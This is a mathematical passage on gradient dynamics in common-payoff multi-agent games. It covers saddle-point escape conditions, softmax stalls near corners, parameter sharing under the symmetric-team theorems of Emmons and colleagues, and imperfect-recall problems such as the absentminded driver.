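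*Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for escaping saddle points without noise. The method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the cost has an escape direction, so that the combined function has a slope at the saddle and the run moves through it. Each step requires the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and computing them takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. The method also assumes that the escape curvature changes as the run moves away from the saddle. The two-action game violates this assumption because its Hessian is the same at every joint policy. The penalty is therefore constant and adds no slope, so it gives agents at $(1/3,1/3)$ no direction in which to leave.

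Du and colleagues' result is about random starting points on a specially built function. Mudrik and colleagues describe it as a result about worst-case starting points, which understates the case against relying on a random start.

### Cases the theorems leave out

**Saddles without strict curvature.** On $x^3$, gradient ascent from a small negative $x$ approaches 0 and never crosses it, so an interval of starting points leads to a point that is not a local optimum. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that linear networks with three or more layers can also have non-strict saddles, while the corresponding points in two-layer networks are strict saddles.

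Noise may not help either if the steps shrink quickly. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) studies a similar situation in an urn to which balls of two colours are added at random. The proportion of one colour drifts towards a certain value from one side and away from it on the other. The proportion can settle at that value if the ratio of the drift to the remaining distance is below 1/2, because the drift then closes the distance so slowly that the shrinking noise may never carry the proportion past that value. For a function like $x^3$, the ratio falls to zero as $x$ approaches 0, which suggests that stochastic gradient ascent with steps of $1/n$ can also get stuck there.

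Jin and colleagues note that telling saddle points from local optima is NP-hard for smooth functions in general. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely, as it is for computing Nash equilibria.

When the parameters are constrained, projection can send many different points to the same place, so the update has no inverse and the stable manifold argument fails. Projected gradient ascent can then get stuck at a stationary point that is not a local optimum. For example, when maximising $x^2-xy-y$ with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the point $(0,0)$ is stationary, but raising $x$ alone increases the objective from 0 to $x^2$. From $(0.1,1)$ with steps of 0.1, the projection sets $x$ to zero on the second step, and the run reaches $(0,0)$ on the tenth and stays there. All starting points close to $(0.1,1)$ also lead to $(0,0)$, so a random start has a positive probability of ending there.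 Noise in $x$ would let the run escape.

Constraints also determine which points are local optima. In the two-action game, the reward has a curvature of $+3$ along the diagonal even at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so these corners are local optima only because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

The function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ has no stationary points, but gradient ascent on it increases $x$ without bound while the gradient approaches zero. Theorems about convergence to saddles don't apply to such a run, because it has no finite limit. Softmax scores behave this way when a policy becomes deterministic.

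Escaping every saddle guarantees the best value only if all local optima are equally good. Jin and colleagues list problems for which this is known, including several kinds of matrix factorisation. The two-action game is not one of them, and agents that leave its saddle because of symmetric noise are as likely to move towards $(0,0)$ as towards $(1,1)$. The noise that moves a run off a saddle is usually too weak to move it out of a local optimum. At the noise level in Jin and colleagues' algorithm, moving between local optima can take a number of steps exponential in the number of parameters.

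## Checking the escape conditions for policies in a game

The escape theorems assume that every saddle is strict, that the gradient noise has a component in the escape direction, that the objective is smooth, and that the parameter space has no boundary. Whether agents in a game meet these assumptions depends on the payoffs and on how each agent estimates its gradient and parameterizes its policy.

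### Which equilibria are saddles

Under the direct parameterisation, stationary points are Nash equilibria if play visits every state, so finding the saddles means classifying the equilibria. *Gradient play in stochastic games* classifies two kinds. Strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of the potential, and fully mixed equilibria, where every agent gives every action positive probability in every state, are saddles unless the potential is constant. The theorem assumes that the potential is the discounted sum of some one-step function, which holds in a common-payoff game, where the potential is the shared value.

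All policies at a strict equilibrium are deterministic, because an agent that mixes actions must be indifferent between them. Every unused action has a negative averaged advantage. If the agents make small changes of total size $\delta$, their separate effects add up to a loss proportional to $\delta$, while their interaction has an effect of order $\delta^2$, so the loss is larger when $\delta$ is small. At $(0,0)$ in the two-action game, the loss is $p+q$ and the interaction is $3pq$.

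At a fully mixed equilibrium, all of an agent's actions are equally good, so the potential doesn't change when only one agent changes its policy. Its second derivative with respect to each policy parameter is therefore zero, and these derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix sum to its trace, which is zero here, so at least one eigenvalue is positive unless they are all zero. In the two-action game, the eigenvalues are 3 and $-3$.

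With two agents and one state, the Hessian at such a point can be zero only if the potential is constant. With three agents, it can be zero even if the potential is not constant. Suppose three agents receive 1 if an even number of them play b, and $-1$ otherwise. If they play a with probabilities $\tfrac12+x$, $\tfrac12+y$ and $\tfrac12+z$, the expected reward is $8xyz$. At $x=y=z=0$ the gradient and Hessian are both zero, yet the agents earn $8t^3$ if each raises its probability of playing a by $t$. This point is a non-strict saddle and meets the definition of a second-order stationary point. With exact gradient steps of size 0.1, agents that start at $x=y=z=0.001$ need about 1,240 steps to reach 0.1. Starting ten times closer to this saddle takes about ten times as long, whereas starting ten times closer to a strict saddle adds only a fixed number of steps.

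*Gradient play in stochastic games* leaves open what happens at the remaining equilibria, which are deterministic without being strict or mix only some of the actions. No single verdict can cover them, as a small game shows. Agent 1 plays a with probability $p$, and agent 2 joins with probability $q$ or stays out. If agent 2 stays out, both receive 0. If it joins, both receive 1 when agent 1 plays a and $-1$ when agent 1 plays b, so the expected reward is

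$$J(p,q)=q\,(2p-1).$$

Every point with $q=0$ and $p\le\tfrac12$ is a Nash equilibrium with reward 0, although the best joint policy earns 1. The points with $p<\tfrac12$ are local optima, because joining loses on average at every nearby policy. The point $(\tfrac12,0)$ is a saddle, because the agents earn $2t^2$ if both raise their probabilities by $t$.

These local optima are easier to leave than strict ones because they are flat in one direction. If agent 2 picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, it joins in at least 5 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds agent 1 does better with action a. Agent 1 so plays a more and more often, and once $p$ passes $\tfrac12$, agent 2 gains by joining. The same exploration would not move agents away from $(0,0)$ in the two-action game, where action a is still the worse choice when the other agent plays it only 5 per cent of the time.

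The classification also depends on the objective being an expected sum of rewards. Hu and Xia (2025), in *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games*, study teams that maximise the long-run average reward minus $\beta$ times its variance. They prove that strict local equilibria are still strict local maxima, but some stationary points are now saddles that a single agent can leave by itself. If the objective has zero slope along a change of policy that alters the average reward, it curves upwards, because it contains a term equal to $\beta$ times the square of the change in average reward. For example, if one agent takes a sure reward of 1 with probability $p$ and a sure reward of 0 otherwise, its objective with $\beta=2$ is $p-2p(1-p)$, which is stationary at $p=\tfrac14$, the worst policy available. The objective also has a strict local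 optimum at $p=0$, where the agent always takes the worse reward, because taking the better one occasionally raises the variance penalty by more than it raises the average reward. Hu and Xia leave non-strict equilibria for further work.

### Noise in the escape direction

Suppose each agent in the two-action game has one logit, $u$ for agent 1 and $w$ for agent 2, and estimates its gradient with REINFORCE, as the reward times the score. At the saddle, both agents play a with probability $\tfrac13$. Each agent's score is $\tfrac23$ after a and $-\tfrac13$ after b.

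With probability $\tfrac19$ both play a, and each estimate is $2\times\tfrac23=\tfrac43$. With probability $\tfrac49$ both play b, and each estimate is $-\tfrac13$. After a mismatch both estimates are zero. The escape direction is the one in which both logits change equally, so the component of the estimates along it is their sum divided by $\sqrt2$. This component has mean zero and variance

$$\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac{(8/3)^2}{2}+\tfrac49\cdot\tfrac{(2/3)^2}{2}=\tfrac{40}{81}\approx0.49.$$

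Without a baseline, the two estimates are always equal here, so all the noise lies in the escape direction. With the expected reward of $\tfrac23$ subtracted as a baseline, mismatches also produce updates, which mostly push the two logits in opposite directions, and the variance along the escape direction falls to $\tfrac{16}{81}$. For any constant baseline $b$, this variance is $(40-48b+18b^2)/81$, which is never less than $\tfrac{8}{81}$.

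| What each agent multiplies by its score | Variance along the escape direction | Variance along the contracting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 40/81 | 0 |
| Reward minus 2/3 | 16/81 | 8/81 |
| Reward minus 4/3 | 8/81 | 32/81 |
| Reward plus 1 | 106/81 | 18/81 |
| Exact averaged advantage | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that accurate critics can keep agents at a saddle. At any fully mixed equilibrium, every action of every agent has an averaged advantage of zero. If the agents use exact averaged advantages instead of sampled rewards, all their estimates are zero, so they stay at the saddle if they start there. A learned critic's errors add some noise, but there is no guarantee of how much of it points in the escape direction.

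Private rewards can also cancel the noise in the escape direction, because a potential determines the expected gradients but not how the noise is distributed. In a variant of the two-action game, both agents receive 0 when they match. When they differ, the agent that played a receives $-1$ and the other receives $-2$. Agent 1 still gains $3q-1$ on average by playing a instead of b, so the expected gradients and the potential are the same as before. At the saddle, a match gives both agents estimates of zero, and a mismatch gives one agent $\tfrac23$ and the other $-\tfrac23$. The two estimates always sum to zero, so no sampled update from the saddle moves the agents in the escape direction. Some noise in that direction returns once the agents have moved sideways from the saddle, but it is weak at first.

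### Enlarged steps and one-signed rewards

The modified policy gradient that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 relies on sampling noise alone to escape saddle points. They designed it for a single agent, but in a common-payoff game the agents' combined update is the same as that of a single learner whose policy is the joint policy.

To make sure that the noise reaches the escape direction, Zhang and colleagues assume that all rewards have the same sign and a size of at least $L_R>0$. They also make an assumption about the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the score varies in each direction of parameter space:

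$$F(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}\big].$$

Its smallest eigenvalue must be at least some $L_I>0$ at every $\theta$. One-signed rewards cannot cancel, so every action value has a size of at least $L_R/(1-\gamma)$. The gradient estimate multiplies an unbiased estimate of this value by the score and by $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the estimate without a baseline, the mean squared component in any direction is therefore at least

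$$\frac{L_R^2\,L_I}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

At a stationary point, this mean square is the variance, so the gradient estimate is noisy in every direction, including the escape direction. For independent agents, the Fisher matrix splits into one block per agent because their scores are independent in any given state and average to zero. The team therefore meets the Fisher condition if every agent does.

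The two-action game violates the condition on rewards because a mismatch gives zero reward. Adding 1 to every reward fixes this, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and raises the variance along the escape direction from 40/81 to 106/81. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a shift never changes which policies are optimal in an infinite discounted problem. The shift can change the optimal policies if the agents' actions affect when the game ends, because the agents then earn extra reward by prolonging it.

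The algorithm usually takes steps of size $\alpha$ but occasionally takes a larger one of size $\beta$. The large step turns the noise into a noticeable displacement, which the curvature increases during the small steps that follow. To find an approximate second-order stationary point with tolerance $\epsilon$, the proof sets $\beta$ to order $\epsilon^2$ and $\alpha$ to order $\epsilon^{9/2}$, with a large step about every $1/\epsilon^5$ updates. This takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^9$ updates in total, ignoring logarithms, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires a billion times as many. Adding artificial noise, as Jin and colleagues do, takes only on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ updates under their smoothness conditions and requires no assumption about rewards or the Fisher matrix.

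Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing up and keep upright. A small neural network computed the mean of the Gaussian policy, and rewards ranged from about $-17.2$ to $-0.5$. Over 30 runs, the version with enlarged steps reached a higher return than both REINFORCE and the same algorithm with ordinary steps. They then added 10 to every reward, making some positive and leaving others negative. The return fell and varied more between runs, which they attribute to runs ending at different saddles or other stationary points.

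That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The curvature at the points where runs ended was not reported. Enlarged steps also raise the average step size, and adding 10 changes the amount of noise everywhere, not only near saddles. The results with baselines were also mixed. Subtracting an estimate of the state's value did better than using no baseline, but an estimate of the advantage from one-step differences did worse than using no baseline.

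### Smoothness and speed in logits

Softmax policies meet the smoothness condition in finite games with bounded rewards, because the derivatives of the objective with respect to the logits are bounded. The updates also need no projection. In the two-action game, the gradient changes by at most about 0.38 times the distance the logits move, so the theorem about random starting points applies for step sizes up to about 2.6. Random starting logits then lead to the saddle with probability zero.

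*Gradient play in stochastic games* leaves softmax policies to future work, but its result for fully mixed equilibria carries over with little effort. With one logit fixed in each state to remove redundancy, logits are a smooth change of coordinates inside the policy set, so they preserve the number of positive and negative eigenvalues at a stationary point. They do change their size. Each derivative gains a factor of $p(1-p)=\tfrac29$, and the Hessian at the saddle becomes

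$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\cdot\left(\tfrac29\right)^2\\3\cdot\left(\tfrac29\right)^2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac4{27}\\\tfrac4{27}&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac4{27}\approx\pm0.15$. With a step size of 0.1, a small displacement grows by 1.5 per cent per step, so it takes about 313 steps to grow a hundredfold. Direct parameterisation takes 18.

Much of this difference comes from scale, because the logits allow larger steps. With a step size of 2.5, the hundredfold growth takes 15 steps. Sampling noise also helps the agents leave the saddle. If they start exactly at the saddle with a step size of 0.1, and the curvature and noise are held at their values there, their typical displacement reaches 0.5 after about 31 steps without a baseline and 53 with a baseline of $\tfrac23$. A saddle in the middle of the policy space is therefore a minor obstacle for softmax learners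 in this game.

### Near-certain policies

Zhang and colleagues state that Gibbs policies, another name for softmax policies, easily satisfy their conditions. Strictly, a softmax policy with one score per action never satisfies the condition on the Fisher matrix. Adding the same number to all the scores in a state doesn't change the policy, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. This is harmless because the objective doesn't change either when the scores shift together, and the escape direction is always perpendicular to that shift. Fixing one score per state removes the problem.

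Near-certain policies cause a more serious failure. With one logit per agent, the Fisher matrix of the two-action game has $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ on its diagonal. Both entries are $\tfrac29$ at the saddle, but an agent's entry is about 0.01 when it plays action $a$ 1 per cent of the time, and approaches zero as its logit becomes more extreme. No positive lower bound $L_I$ holds everywhere, so the theorem gives no finite bound on the number of updates. Keeping the logits between $-5$ and 5 would make $L_I$ about 0.0066, but it would also reintroduce boundaries to the parameter space, and projecting onto them interferes with the escape argument.

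Both the gradient and its noise shrink near a corner, even a very bad one. At $p=0.99$ and $q=0.01$ the agents mismatch in 98 per cent of rounds, and after a mismatch they receive nothing and make no update. The gradient in logits has length 0.022 and the largest curvature is 0.019. With a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.022$, this is an approximate second-order stationary point, although it is nearly the worst joint policy in the game. So even if a theorem guarantees that the agents reach such a point in logits, they may receive almost no reward.

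The agents eventually leave this corner. With exact gradients and steps of 0.1, $q$ takes about 550 steps to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. If the agents start ten times closer to the corner, it takes about 5,100 steps. With direct parameterisation, the rise from 0.01 takes three steps.

Softmax learners can converge to a poor local optimum even though the gradient vanishes there. Near $(0,0)$ with $p=q$, the probability $p$ shrinks at a rate of about $p^2$, so it falls roughly as $1/t$. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* proves that softmax policy gradient can converge to such a corner in a game with several states. Each of two agents moves between local states A, B and C, and its reward depends only on its own state and action. The agents affect each other only at B, where how an agent leaves depends on whether the other is there too. Every softmax policy keeps all states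 reachable, so the convergence to a poor optimum is not caused by agents failing to visit some states.

### How long softmax learners can stall

Even a single agent, which has no poor local optima to fall into, can be held up near a corner. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to actions that are worse than average. Suppose three actions pay 1, 0.8 and 0, and the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.9 and 0.09. Its average reward is 0.73. The softmax gradient of an action's score is the action's probability times its advantage, which gives

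$$0.01\times0.27=0.0027,\qquad0.9\times0.07=0.063,\qquad0.09\times(-0.73)=-0.066.$$

The useless third action pulls the average below 0.8, so the second action looks better than average and its score rises 23 times as fast as the best action's. The best action's probability therefore falls at first, even though its score is rising. Mei and Osband show that this can make the escape exponentially slow. They propose weighting each term of the gradient by the action's advantage and by how improbable the action was. For a single state, they prove that a limiting version of this method escapes a region near any such corner in time that grows only logarithmically with the initial ratio between the probabilities.

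With two agents, each can hold up the other. In the game where agent 2 joins or stays out, suppose that both agents use softmax policies and start at $p=q=0.1$. Joining loses at first, so $q$ falls. Agent 1 learns to play a only from the rounds in which agent 2 joins, and these become rarer. With very small steps, the quantity

$$2\Big(w+\frac1{1-q}\Big)-\frac1{p(1-p)}$$

stays constant, where $w$ is the logit of $q$. By the time $p$ reaches $\tfrac12$, $q$ has dropped to about 0.0035. Joining then starts to pay, but agent 2 now joins so seldom that its recovery is just as slow. With steps of 0.1, $q$ takes about 16,000 steps to get back to 0.1. Starting from $p=q=0.05$, it drops to about 0.00001, and getting to $p=0.95$ with $q$ back at 0.05 takes about 5 million steps. The delay grows exponentially with $1/p$ at the start. Direct parameterisation does worse still in this game. From $p=q=0.1$,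 $q$ reaches zero after two steps, and without exploration the agents never move again.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, build a long chain of such delays for a single agent. With a step size $\eta$, their problem takes softmax policy gradient at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average distance from the optimal value down to 0.07, where $|S|$ is the number of states, rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, appears in an exponent of an exponent. The bound requires $\gamma>0.96$, a large enough number of states and a step size below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$.

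The conditions are otherwise favourable. The gradients are exact, the agent starts by choosing all actions with equal probability, and training starts equally often in every state. No state has more than three actions. The distribution mismatch is at most $|S|$, so poor coverage does not explain the delay.

In the main states of the chain, the best action leads towards an earlier part of the chain, and the alternatives give an immediate reward of about half the best value. Until the agent has learned what to do in the earlier states, the best action looks worse than the alternatives, so its probability keeps falling. By the time it looks better, its probability is so small that its gradient is tiny. Li and colleagues prove that learning in each main state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two states before. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states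 two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

An earlier upper bound for softmax policy gradient grows as $1/\epsilon$, but Li and colleagues point out that it also contains the inverse of the best action's smallest probability during the run. This factor is enormous in their chain, so the bound does not guarantee fast learning there. The polynomial bounds for escaping saddles are also consistent with their result, because a near-certain policy can satisfy the definition of an approximate second-order stationary point long before it performs well.

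A single-agent problem is a common-payoff game in which the other agents' actions have no effect. Exact softmax policy gradient therefore has no general polynomial-time guarantee in common-payoff games, even when every local optimum is the best joint policy. Natural policy gradient avoids the delay in the single-agent case by rescaling the gradient so that updates to rare actions aren't slowed. It needs on the order of $1/\big((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon\big)$ updates, regardless of the number of states. In the two-action game, the same rescaling moves the agents out of the mismatched corners quickly, but it also moves them to $(0,0)$ faster if they start near it.

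## When several agents share one policy

So far, each agent has had its own parameters. Developers of multi-agent systems often train a single policy for all the agents instead, a practice called parameter sharing. Each agent still draws its own actions, but all their experience goes into the same update. In a one-state game, ten agents with five actions each have 40 free action probabilities if their policies are separate, but only four if they share one. However, agents that share a policy must use the same probabilities whenever they observe the same thing.

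If all $n$ agents follow the policy $\pi$, learning climbs the function

$$F(\pi)=J(\pi,\pi,\dots,\pi).$$

In the two-action game this is $F(p)=1-2p+3p^2$, which has a minimum at $p=1/3$ and local maxima at $p=0$ and $p=1$. Sharing one policy therefore turns the saddle into a minimum, and gradient ascent moves away from it from either side. Every start below $1/3$ still leads to the trap at (b,b).

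Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, use a game with the opposite difficulty, in which the agents should behave differently. Two self-driving taxis each choose between taking one group of people home and taking another group to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different trips and 1 if they choose the same trip. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of choosing work, the expected reward is

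$$J(p,q)=1+p+q-2pq=\tfrac32-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

With a shared policy, this becomes $F(p)=\tfrac32-2(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The taxis do best when each tosses a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. They cannot use either of the joint policies that earn 2, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

If the taxis have separate parameters, the coin toss is a strict saddle. The reward rises by $2t^2$ if one taxi raises its probability by $t$ and the other lowers it by $t$. Taxis that start with identical policies and follow exact gradients stay identical and converge to this saddle. Sampling noise separates them. With a step size of 0.1, the gap between $p$ and $q$ grows by 20 per cent per step, so a gap of 0.001 reaches 0.1 in 26 steps. With shared parameters, noise moves both taxis together, so it never separates them.

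The taxis can take different trips while sharing parameters if they play repeatedly and see the outcome of each round. Each tosses a coin every round until they choose different trips, which takes two rounds on average, and then repeats its last choice. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar policy for a game in which two agents try to pick the same colour.

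The colour game shows why a designer might want symmetry. A match on red pays 10, a match on yellow, blue or green pays 12, and a mismatch pays nothing. Two agents trained together can settle on blue and earn 12. If one of them is later paired with an agent that settled on green in another training run, they earn nothing. If both agents treat yellow, blue and green alike and choose among them at random, they earn only 4 on average. The best policy with this symmetry is therefore to choose red, which earns 10 with any partner that reasons the same way.

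### Which agents can share

A symmetry of a game is a way of exchanging the agents' roles that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Two agents are in the same orbit if some symmetry moves one into the other's role. A symmetric joint policy gives all agents in an orbit the same policy, but agents in different orbits may have different policies.

The designer can choose how much symmetry to impose. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, four robots stand at the corners of a square, and each holds either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the robot there and the robots at the two neighbouring corners. A group adds 2 to the total if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and nothing if it can't get drink. If all four robots share a policy, the best policy is to hold drink with probability $2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$, for an expected total of about 6.63. If only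 opposite robots share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8.

Agents with different abilities or starting positions can also be symmetric if chance assigns these roles after the designer has fixed the policy. Suppose two robots need a resource that only one can use. Each robot's need is high or low with equal probability, and only that robot learns which. The resource is worth 6 to the team if a robot with high need gets it and 4 if a robot with low need does. Each robot can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

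The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high. It earns $121/24$, or about 5.04. Emmons and colleagues give 4.28, but in their sum they use 4 for some outcomes that are worth 5 or 6 under their own rules. If the robots can use different policies, one can be aggressive whenever its need is high while the other is always cautious, which earns 5.25.

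### Why no single agent can improve a shared optimum

Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game, every local optimum among symmetric joint policies is a Nash equilibrium. The learner compares only small changes that all the agents in an orbit make together, but at the optimum no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, even by a large amount.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose one agent could gain $g>0$ by switching to action $a$. By symmetry, so could each of the $k$ agents in its orbit. Now let each of these agents play $a$ with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follow the shared policy. The new joint policy, $\pi_\epsilon$, is still symmetric. Exactly one agent switches with probability $k\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{k-1}$, which raises the expected reward by $g$. Two or more switch with probability at most $\tfrac12k(k-1)\epsilon^2$,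 which costs at most $R$, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Therefore

$$F(\pi_\epsilon)-F(\pi)\;\ge\;k\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{k-1}g-\tfrac12k(k-1)\,\epsilon^2R.$$

For small enough $\epsilon$ the gain is larger than the cost, so the original policy was not a local optimum.

Suppose both taxis choose work with probability 0.6 and earn 1.48. Either alone could gain 0.12 by always driving home. If each instead switches to driving home in 1 per cent of rounds, exactly one taxi switches in 1.98 per cent of rounds and both switch in 0.01 per cent. The reward rises by about 0.0023. If both always drove home, the reward would fall to 1.

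The chain rule gives the same result under a weaker condition. When all the agents are interchangeable, the gradient of $F$ is $n$ times the gradient with respect to any one agent's policy, so a stationary shared policy is stationary for each agent separately. Because the reward is linear in each agent's own policy, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This argument also covers minima such as $p=1/3$ in the two-action game. A Nash equilibrium is therefore as weak a guarantee for agents that share a policy as for agents that learn separately. The theorem does show that restricting the agents to one policy does not create endpoints that a single agent could improve.

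Training a single agent further therefore cannot raise the reward. While taxi 2 tosses a coin, taxi 1 earns 1.5 whatever it does. Training the taxis in turn can still succeed if taxi 1 happens to drift. For example, if it drifts to choosing work 60 per cent of the time, taxi 2 can raise the reward to 1.6 by always driving home, and taxi 1 can then raise it to 2 by always driving to work.

The guarantee weakens gradually when its assumptions hold only approximately. If each agent's payoffs differ from the common ones by at most $\epsilon$, no agent can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone. If the joint policy is within a total variation distance $\delta$ of a symmetric local optimum, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$, no agent can gain more than $4\delta$ times the largest payoff. For taxis that choose work with probability 0.51, this bound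 is about 0.08 and the true gain is about 0.01. The theorem also extends to several competing teams if each team is at a symmetric local optimum given what the others do.

Tasks with many steps are a more serious limitation. Emmons and colleagues assume that an agent draws a complete plan before play starts, with an action for every situation. Neural network policies usually draw a new action at each step instead. If agents remember everything, both kinds of policy can produce the same behaviour, but a small change to one can correspond to a large change to the other.

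In the earlier hallway example, the agent stops for a reward of 1. If it entered the room, it would take the worthless action instead of the one that earns 10. Moving 1 per cent of its probability to the plan "enter and take the rewarding action" raises its reward to 1.09. But if it enters with probability $x$ and takes the rewarding action there with probability $y$, it earns $1-x+10xy$, which is at most 1 when $y$ is below 0.1. Its policy is therefore a local optimum in step-by-step probabilities, although the agent could gain 9 by switching to that plan. If the agents observe the state and training covers every state, agent-wise gradient domination rules out such local optima.

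The proof also requires that an agent can move a little probability onto one action. A Gaussian policy over continuous actions cannot do this, because changing its mean or variance shifts probability across the whole range.

### What happens when the agents may differ

Emmons and colleagues also show that, in games they call non-degenerate, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic.

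A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two agents are each indifferent between their action and another one. A mixed equilibrium is degenerate if every combination of the actions in use gives the same payoff. A non-degenerate game has no degenerate equilibria.

At a non-degenerate deterministic equilibrium, at most one agent can change its action without loss. As with a strict equilibrium, small joint deviations therefore cannot improve on the equilibrium, because the losses from single deviations outweigh any gain from joint ones.

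At a mixed equilibrium, no agent can change the expected reward by choosing differently among the actions it uses. Since the game is non-degenerate, some group of two or more agents can change it by acting together. Suppose the smallest such group has $m$ agents, and some combination of their actions gives a higher expected reward than the equilibrium. If each agent in the group shifts a share $\epsilon$ of its probability to its action in that combination, the expected reward rises by $\epsilon^m$ times the difference. For the taxis, $m=2$, and one home trip and one work trip give a reward 0.5 higher than the coin toss, so the gain is $\epsilon^2/2$.

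With two agents, $m$ is always 2, so the point is a strict saddle. With more agents, it may not be strict. Suppose four agents earn 1 if an odd number of them play b and $-1$ otherwise. Their best shared policy is a fair coin toss, which earns 0, although they would earn 1 if one played b and the others a. From the coin toss, the expected reward stays at 0 unless all four agents change their policies, so once they stop sharing a policy, this point is a non-strict saddle, like the one in the similar game with three agents.

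Agents can remain at a deterministic shared optimum after they stop sharing a policy, even if it is well below the best joint policy. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots each choose a, b or c. The team earns 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. The best shared policy is always to choose a. If each robot instead chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one robot chooses b only 39 per cent of the time. Any single robot that switches from a reduces the reward to zero, so the robots keep choosing a after sharing ends. The same holds if the reward for one b and nine c's is 2, and the robots then earn half the best reward.

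Degeneracy can break this stability. Suppose two agents earn 1 if either plays a, 1.1 if one plays b and the other c, and $-10$ if both play b or both play c. Always playing a is the unique best shared policy. But each agent is indifferent among its actions while the other plays a, so the reward rises by 0.00001 if one agent shifts 1 per cent of its probability to b and the other shifts 1 per cent to c.

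### How often shared optima are unstable

To estimate how common such instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric common-payoff games with GAMUT, a program suite that generates test games. For random games, they drew each payoff uniformly between $-100$ and 100. For coordination games, they drew payoffs between 0 and 100 when all agents chose the same action and between $-100$ and 0 otherwise. They generated 100 games for each combination of two to five agents and two to five actions.

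They ran two methods ten times each on every game, starting from random policies. One was sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), a general method for local optimisation under constraints. The other was the replicator dynamic, the learning rule that Biggar and Papadimitriou study. They treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum because they had no practical way to compute the true optimum.

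| Games | Best policy found is mixed | One run finds it (SLSQP / replicator) | At least one of ten runs finds it (SLSQP / replicator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 agents, 2 actions | 36% | 92% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| Random, 5 agents, 5 actions | 47% | 31% / 30% | 91% / 87% |
| Coordination, 2 agents, 2 actions | 0% | 59% / 58% | 99% / 100% |
| Coordination, 5 agents, 5 actions | 0% | 25% / 24% | 92% / 90% |

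The best shared policy was mixed in 36 to 60 per cent of random games, depending on their size, and was therefore unstable once the agents could use different policies. Across both kinds of game, single runs found the best known policy 24 to 93 per cent of the time. For every combination, one or more of ten runs found it in at least 87 per cent of games.

The coordination games resemble the two-action game, because every action that all agents can match on is a local optimum. Single runs succeeded 51 to 59 per cent of the time with two actions and 24 to 33 per cent with five. Picking one of the actions at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time with two actions and 20 per cent with five, so one run of local search was only slightly better than a guess. These results come from small games with exact updates. The share of unstable optima also depends on how the researchers sampled the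 payoffs, so it is weak evidence of how common instability is in applications.

Instability can greatly reduce the common payoff if the agents adjust at the same time. Emmons and colleagues took the random games with unstable optima, changed each agent's payoffs by a tiny amount in the most harmful way possible, and let all agents switch to their best responses at once. The common payoff fell by 56 to 90 per cent on average, depending on the size of the game. For example, if both taxis come to prefer the home trip very slightly, both drive home and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.

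### One agent that forgets

An agent that cannot remember whether it has faced a decision before must use the same probabilities each time, just as agents that share a policy do. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this can happen to AI systems. For example, many copies of one system may run without shared memory, or a developer may test a system in simulations that it cannot tell apart from real use.

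The standard example is the absentminded driver. In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a driver passes up to three identical exits and cannot remember how many have gone by. Taking the third exit pays 10, driving past all three pays 1, and taking either of the first two pays nothing. If the driver continues at each exit with probability $c$, the expected reward is

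$$U(c)=10c^2(1-c)+c^3=10c^2-9c^3.$$

The expected payoff, as a function of the probability $c$ of continuing, has slope $20c-27c^2$, which is zero at $c=0$ and at $c=20/27$. Always exiting is therefore stationary, although it earns nothing. Continuing with probability $20/27$ earns about 1.83, the most any policy of this kind can earn, while always continuing earns 1.

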